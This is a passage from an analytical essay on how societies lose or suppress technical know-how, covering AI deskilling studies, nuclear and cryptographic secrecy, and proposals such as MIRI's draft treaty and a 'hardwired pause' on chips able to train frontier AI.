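| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
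| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 24 minutes | 86% |

Those who used the model as a teacher did about as well as the programmers without AI, or better. But there were only about four people per pattern of use, and they chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) therefore attributes only the average difference between the two groups to AI.

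Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because its members ran into errors and had to fix them on their own. If so, an assistant that prevents errors also removes some of the practice that builds tacit skill. The experiment lasted only about an hour, so it cannot show whether the AI group would have caught up later. The work came out of a research programme at Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant and would presumably have preferred a different result.

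Experienced people may lose skills after they start working with AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to point out suspicious growths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results for 1,443 examinations that the doctors carried out without the tool. In the three months before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months after the tool became routine, the rate fell to 22.4 percent in the examinations they still did without it.

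The estimated fall was six percentage points, but the true fall could plausibly be as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or the season might explain some of it. The review found no other study with direct evidence of clinicians losing skill, and *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* also describes the evidence as scarce. Three months is also a very short time to forget a skill that one still uses. The doctors may have become less watchful because they had grown used to relying on a machine, and they might recover quickly if it were taken away.

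Neither study shows that AI makes people less skilled in general. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites one supervised test in which people who asked AI for explanations later did at least as well without it as others did, and it expects the effect to vary with the task and the person's experience. It also warns that employers measure how much their staff produce but rarely what newcomers learn. A company could therefore lose skill for years while its output rose, and it would find out only when it needed the skill, as the managers who restarted Fogbank production did.

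Contact between experts may also decline. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41 million research papers which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, but engagement between scientists fell by 22 percent. In mathematics, Chuma and colleagues report an observation by Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, that people who get a result by prompting a model often cannot answer questions about it or give a talk on it. This leads to fewer seminars and collaborations, and few newcomers join the field. People pass on most tacit knowledge through this kind of contact.

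AI companies are probably more at risk of losing skills this way than hospitals, because their engineers have handed over more of their work. Junior staff already make up a smaller share of Anthropic's hires than they used to. Today's senior engineers learned by writing and debugging code themselves, but their successors may have to learn mostly by reviewing what a model has written, and nobody knows whether that is enough.

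### When only the models have the skill

Suppose this continued for a generation. Models would write the code, find the faults and plan most of the training runs, while the people who once did this work by hand retired. Their successors could say what they wanted from a new model but could not build one unaided. The know-how would not have been uninvented, because the models could still do the work. The skill would have moved into equipment, as it did with PCR, and society would depend on that equipment continuing to run.

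If AI chips alone became scarce, people could still get explanations and code from the models, because existing chips would last for years and ordinary computers can run compressed models slowly. But they could not train large models, and the models would be of limited help in making new chips. For example, people might learn from a model how the optics of a lithography machine work, but not how Zeiss makes the mirrors.

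Losing every computer able to run a capable model would be far worse. The weights might survive on thousands of disks, but nobody can learn anything by reading them, whereas people can read the Rocky Flats notebooks, even though they are incomplete. The survivors would need computers to run the models that could explain how to make computers. They would also be worse off than people facing the same disaster in 2026, when thousands of engineers could still have taught others what they knew without a machine.

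If people had some warning that they would lose the machines, they could use the models to write down part of the skill. A single machine producing ten words a second would write about 315 million words a year, or roughly 3,000 books. These could cover whatever the model can put into words, provided somebody checked them for errors while the instructions could still be tested. Judgment that exists only as a pattern in the weights would be lost with the last working machine, unless people had developed their own through practice.

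The cheapest protection would be for some people to keep training models without AI help. Any university could afford to teach this way with small training runs, but these would not preserve the ability to manage thousands of chips at once.

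## Attempts to suppress or erase knowledge on purpose

Organisations usually lose know-how through neglect, but governments have also tried to suppress it. The United States tried to keep nuclear weapons design secret and to keep strong cryptography out of foreign hands, with very different results.

### Nuclear secrecy

American nuclear secrecy began in 1940, when physicists agreed to hold back papers on fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American researchers had stopped publishing on the subject, so he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

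The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nearly all information about nuclear weapons design secret from the moment it existed, even if the person who worked it out had never seen a government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin, tested this rule by planning to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The article's author, Howard Morland, was a journalist with little scientific training who had pieced the design together from unclassified books, interviews and tours of weapons plants.

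The government sued, and in March a judge forbade publication. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article without a large industry and a team of able scientists, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. During the six months the ban lasted, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, because officials had declassified it by mistake. In September a newspaper printed a letter by a computer programmer who had worked out much of the same design, and the government dropped the case the next day. Readers had also learned from the lawsuit that Morland was broadly right, which they could not have known otherwise.

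Secrecy failed to protect the principle of the hydrogen bomb, which five countries had already discovered. It protected the dimensions, materials and manufacturing methods better, because fewer people knew them and an outsider could not work them out from material in a library. There is no public evidence that Morland's article helped another country build the weapon.

Secrecy also makes know-how easier to lose by accident. Fogbank was a secret material, so when its makers left, no university or competing company was using the process for making it.

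### Strong cryptography

In 1976 and 1977 American university researchers described public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages. British government mathematicians had found the same methods a few years earlier and kept them secret until 1997, but this secrecy did not stop the Americans from finding them independently.

American law treated strong encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. In the 1990s they could usually sell abroad only products with short keys, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about a trillion, possible values. In 1995 a French researcher used borrowed computers to try enough of them to break a message from the Netscape browser in eight days. The domestic version used 128-bit keys, which have 2^88 times as many possible values, making such a search infeasible.

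Programmers soon got around US export controls on encryption. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and within days people were using it abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but closed the case without charges. His supporters printed PGP's source code as a book, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into working software. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The US government lifted most of the controls in 2000.

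The US government also tried to control encryption hardware. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let officials obtain the key. Few people wanted the chip, and they did not need it, because an ordinary computer could encrypt messages without giving officials a key.

The controls did not make knowledge of encryption scarce, but they did weaken the encryption that millions of people used. As late as 2015, security researchers found that many websites still accepted the deliberately weak keys of the 1990s.

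### What made the difference

The two campaigns differed mostly in what a person needed besides the information.

| | Nuclear weapons | Strong cryptography | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical requirement | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | An ordinary computer | Very many advanced chips, for the largest training runs |
| People with the skill | At most about eighty experienced American designers at once | Mathematicians and programmers in dozens of countries | Perhaps 2,000 to 10,000 working engineers |
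| Civilian demand | For nuclear power, not for bombs | From banks, shops and anyone sending private messages | From hundreds of millions of users |
| Can someone send a finished copy over the internet? | No | Yes | Yes, if they have the weights |

Scarce materials probably mattered most. The three physicists at Livermore designed a plausible bomb from library sources, but the design would have been useless without plutonium. PGP required no scarce material, so anyone who had its source code could use it. Civilian demand mattered too, because software companies lobbied against the cryptography rules, while hydrogen bombs had no civilian market.

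AI's ideas and weights are like cryptography in these respects, and its chips are more like plutonium. *The Closing Window*, a 2026 analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, makes similar distinctions. It rates the failure of research restrictions as difficult to reverse and the release of autonomous models as almost impossible to reverse. It considers new chip production much easier to track than chips already sold, because few factories make the best chips, but warns that a new way of making chips could change this.

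### Dismantling the whole system

Hiding a technology leaves the people who use it in place. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Nick Ritchie asks instead how a country could give up nuclear weapons and make the decision hard to reverse. He treats a weapons complex as a network of materials, such as the warheads and the plants that make them; competencies, such as the designers' tacit knowledge; institutions that fund the work and recruit people to do it; and meanings attached to the weapons, such as security or national status.

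These elements support one another. A laboratory that loses its budget cannot train apprentices, and able graduates may not apply to a laboratory whose purpose the public has rejected. BASIC's *Masterclass from Professor Nick Ritchie* describes a 2025 talk in which Ritchie stressed that people have to keep reproducing such a system over time, and that it is hard to rebuild once it starts to break down. The loss of tacit knowledge is therefore only one obstacle to rearmament. A government would also have to rebuild the plants, recreate the organisations and persuade people that it needed the weapons again.

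Ritchie treats irreversibility as something governments can increase, so his account does not require a point after which rearmament is impossible. Ford (2024), in *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament*, is more sceptical of the whole aim, and says people have struggled with it since the prophet Isaiah. Isaiah described swords being beaten into ploughshares, but a smith who can do that can also turn a ploughshare back into a sword. On Ritchie's account, the smith would be less likely to do so if nobody ordered swords and the army had disbanded.

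### Dropping a technology without forgetting it

Some opponents of nuclear weapons expect them to be abandoned, as the penny-farthing bicycle was. If governments came to see nuclear weapons as clumsy and dangerous to their owners, they could get rid of them even though the knowledge of how to build them survived in textbooks.

Suppression would work only if every government reached the same judgment. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, partly because his advisers saw little military use for it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme.

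AI as a whole is unlikely to be abandoned because so many people find it useful. The argument applies better to systems more capable than today's. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, argues in the *Summary* (2026) of its proposed treaty that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. A government that believed this would see no advantage in building one, whatever its rivals did. MIRI is in effect trying to change what Ritchie calls the technology's meaning. But a government that thought it could control such a system would still want to build it first.

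### Restricting research

In MIRI's full proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues suggest that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs and ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to enforce. The ban would cover research on better training methods, ways to train on scattered or consumer hardware, and more efficient AI chips.

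The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and require developers to report those above 10^22. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23, so a company could still train a model of that size if it reported the run. DeepSeek-V3 took about ten times as much, which is over the limit.

These rules would restrict how people may use their knowledge and what they may add to it. Scher and colleagues say the agreement would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications. They do not claim that anyone would forget how to build today's models. People training models of GPT-3's size would keep their skills.

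The research ban resembles the "born secret" rule because it would apply to an idea no matter who had it. But the ban would have to cover far more people, many of whom do related work that would remain legal. It would also have to cover AI systems. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that if a model can do restricted research, letting people run it could do harm, and somebody has to make sure they do not use it for such research.

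### Replacing the chips

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, described it to Nautilus. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones.

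An inference-only chip relies on the difference between running a model, which uses fixed weights, and training it, which changes them. Training requires backpropagation, memory for intermediate results and a constant exchange of updates between chips. The chip would restrict some of the operations that training needs, and its makers could also set it up to run only approved models. In the most extreme version, they would build one model's weights into the circuits so that nobody could change them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) had already asked whether anyone could make secure chips of this general kind.

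*Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by three of the proposal's authors, says that model-specific chips exist but have limited appeal because a better model soon replaces the one built into the chip. A pause would remove that disadvantage. As production of model-specific chips grew, governments would phase out the older chips. Researchers could still use training-capable chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where they would have to declare their work.

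The paper claims that nobody could practically use the knowledge of how to train a frontier model, not that the knowledge would disappear. It even implies that the knowledge would grow, since it says the length of the pause would depend on how quickly training became more efficient.

| Layer | MIRI's draft agreement | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Bans new research that would advance frontier AI | Leaves ideas alone but limits the chips for testing them |
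| Weights | Keeps current, safe applications available | Keeps approved models running |
| Chips | Limits how much training people may do on them | Replaces most of them with chips that cannot train |
| People | Forbids some kinds of work | Gives most engineers no chance to practise at full scale |

Neither proposal tries to erase existing published code, public data or open weights. The hardwired pause would also help preserve chipmaking know-how. TSMC, ASML and Zeiss would keep making advanced chips, so their staff would stay in practice and could return to training-capable designs. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to copy the chip supply chain, which would still exist under the hardwired pause.

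### Objections

Critics say a pause would come too late, because capable open models are already on private disks. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* reports that Chinese hackers have used such a model to break into Taiwanese government websites, and argues that no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools in response. This is a good argument against trying to remove today's capabilities. Both proposals would leave existing models in use and aim to prevent more capable ones, so their supporters can accept it. But timing matters, because any model released before a pause would remain available throughout.

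Secret work is a harder problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* concedes that monitoring known chips cannot rule out progress on training methods in secret data centres. According to the hardwired pause proposal, nobody may ever detect a person training a small model on one computer, but going well beyond current models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. That argument is convincing for the start of a pause but becomes less so as training methods improve, because small secret projects could then achieve more.

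A pause would also obstruct research that has nothing to do with superintelligence. The same improvement in training could help a hospital build a model to read scans and help a company build a larger chatbot. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* would allow low-risk work to continue, including narrow AI for biology and medicine, and would permit more as understanding improved. The scientific preserves would provide another exception. Exceptions reduce the obstruction but don't remove it, because somebody has to decide which research is safe before anyone knows the results, and officials can draw such lines badly, as they did with the cryptography controls. The proposal for a hardwired pause also raises the concern that companies with approved models could become privileged monopolists.

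In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm, partly because governments might regulate it counterproductively. They recommend preparing now but intervening only if automated AI research crosses an agreed danger threshold. Companies would then have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work on safety or on spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would hinder legitimate researchers less than a general ban, but it would also preserve nearly all the skill needed to resume the riskiest research.

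Free Beacon's main objection is the record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It counts five recognised states with nuclear weapons when the treaty was ratified and four more that have acquired them since, and it credits American protection of allies, rather than the treaty, with keeping the number so low. This count is a little unfair to the treaty, since Israel probably had a bomb before it took effect in 1970, and Israel, India and Pakistan never joined. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, though nobody can say how much the treaty helped keep the actual number lower.

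A forum post, *ai is not inevitable*, replies that superintelligence does not exist yet, and that the United States would have reacted far more strongly if North Korea had been building the world's first nuclear weapon. The comparison leaves out that the United States built the first nuclear weapon, and no other state was in a position to stop it. *The hardwired pause* avoids this difficulty by studying only the case in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can be confident that the other is pausing too. Another post, *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety*, argues that governments have made efforts on this scale before when political will was high, but Free Beacon's objection still applies when that will is absent.

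### Ten years and the loss of skill

A ten-year halt would be too short to uninvent frontier AI, because it would end well before most of today's engineers retired. By the earlier estimate, the field would lose most of its expertise during a complete ten-year halt. It would lose much less under the hardwired pause, because people could still train small models, run large clusters for inference and work in the preserves. Decision-makers outside the preserves would lose more, so the first large training runs after a pause would probably have more failures and delays.

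Improvements in method could easily outweigh this loss. Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If the computation needed for the same result kept falling during a ten-year pause, a later team could repeat the run in the same time with fewer chips of the same kind:

| Computation needed halves | Total reduction in ten years | Chips needed to match Astra |
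|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 100,000 |
| Every five years | 4 times | 25,000 |
| Every 16 months, the earlier estimate for image recognition | About 180 times | About 550 |
| Every eight months, the earlier estimate for language models | About 33,000 times | 3 |

The last row simply extends a past rate and shouldn't be read as a forecast. Researchers achieved that rate while their computing power grew every year, and a pause would take away the large experiments that show which methods work at scale. But even progress at the slow rate in the second row would probably help a new team more than its lack of practice would set it back. A chip ban alone would therefore reduce the equipment for building frontier AI while knowledge of how to build it kept improving. To stop that knowledge from growing, governments would also need research restrictions like MIRI's. They would have to keep those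 restrictions in place for decades and extend them to small models to make the knowledge shrink.

A decade-long pause on training frontier models could change institutions before it eroded skills. Companies would have closed their large training teams or moved them to other work, and they would earn their income from approved models running on chips that could run little else. A new frontier model would make those chips less valuable, so the companies that now race to train such models might lobby to keep the pause.
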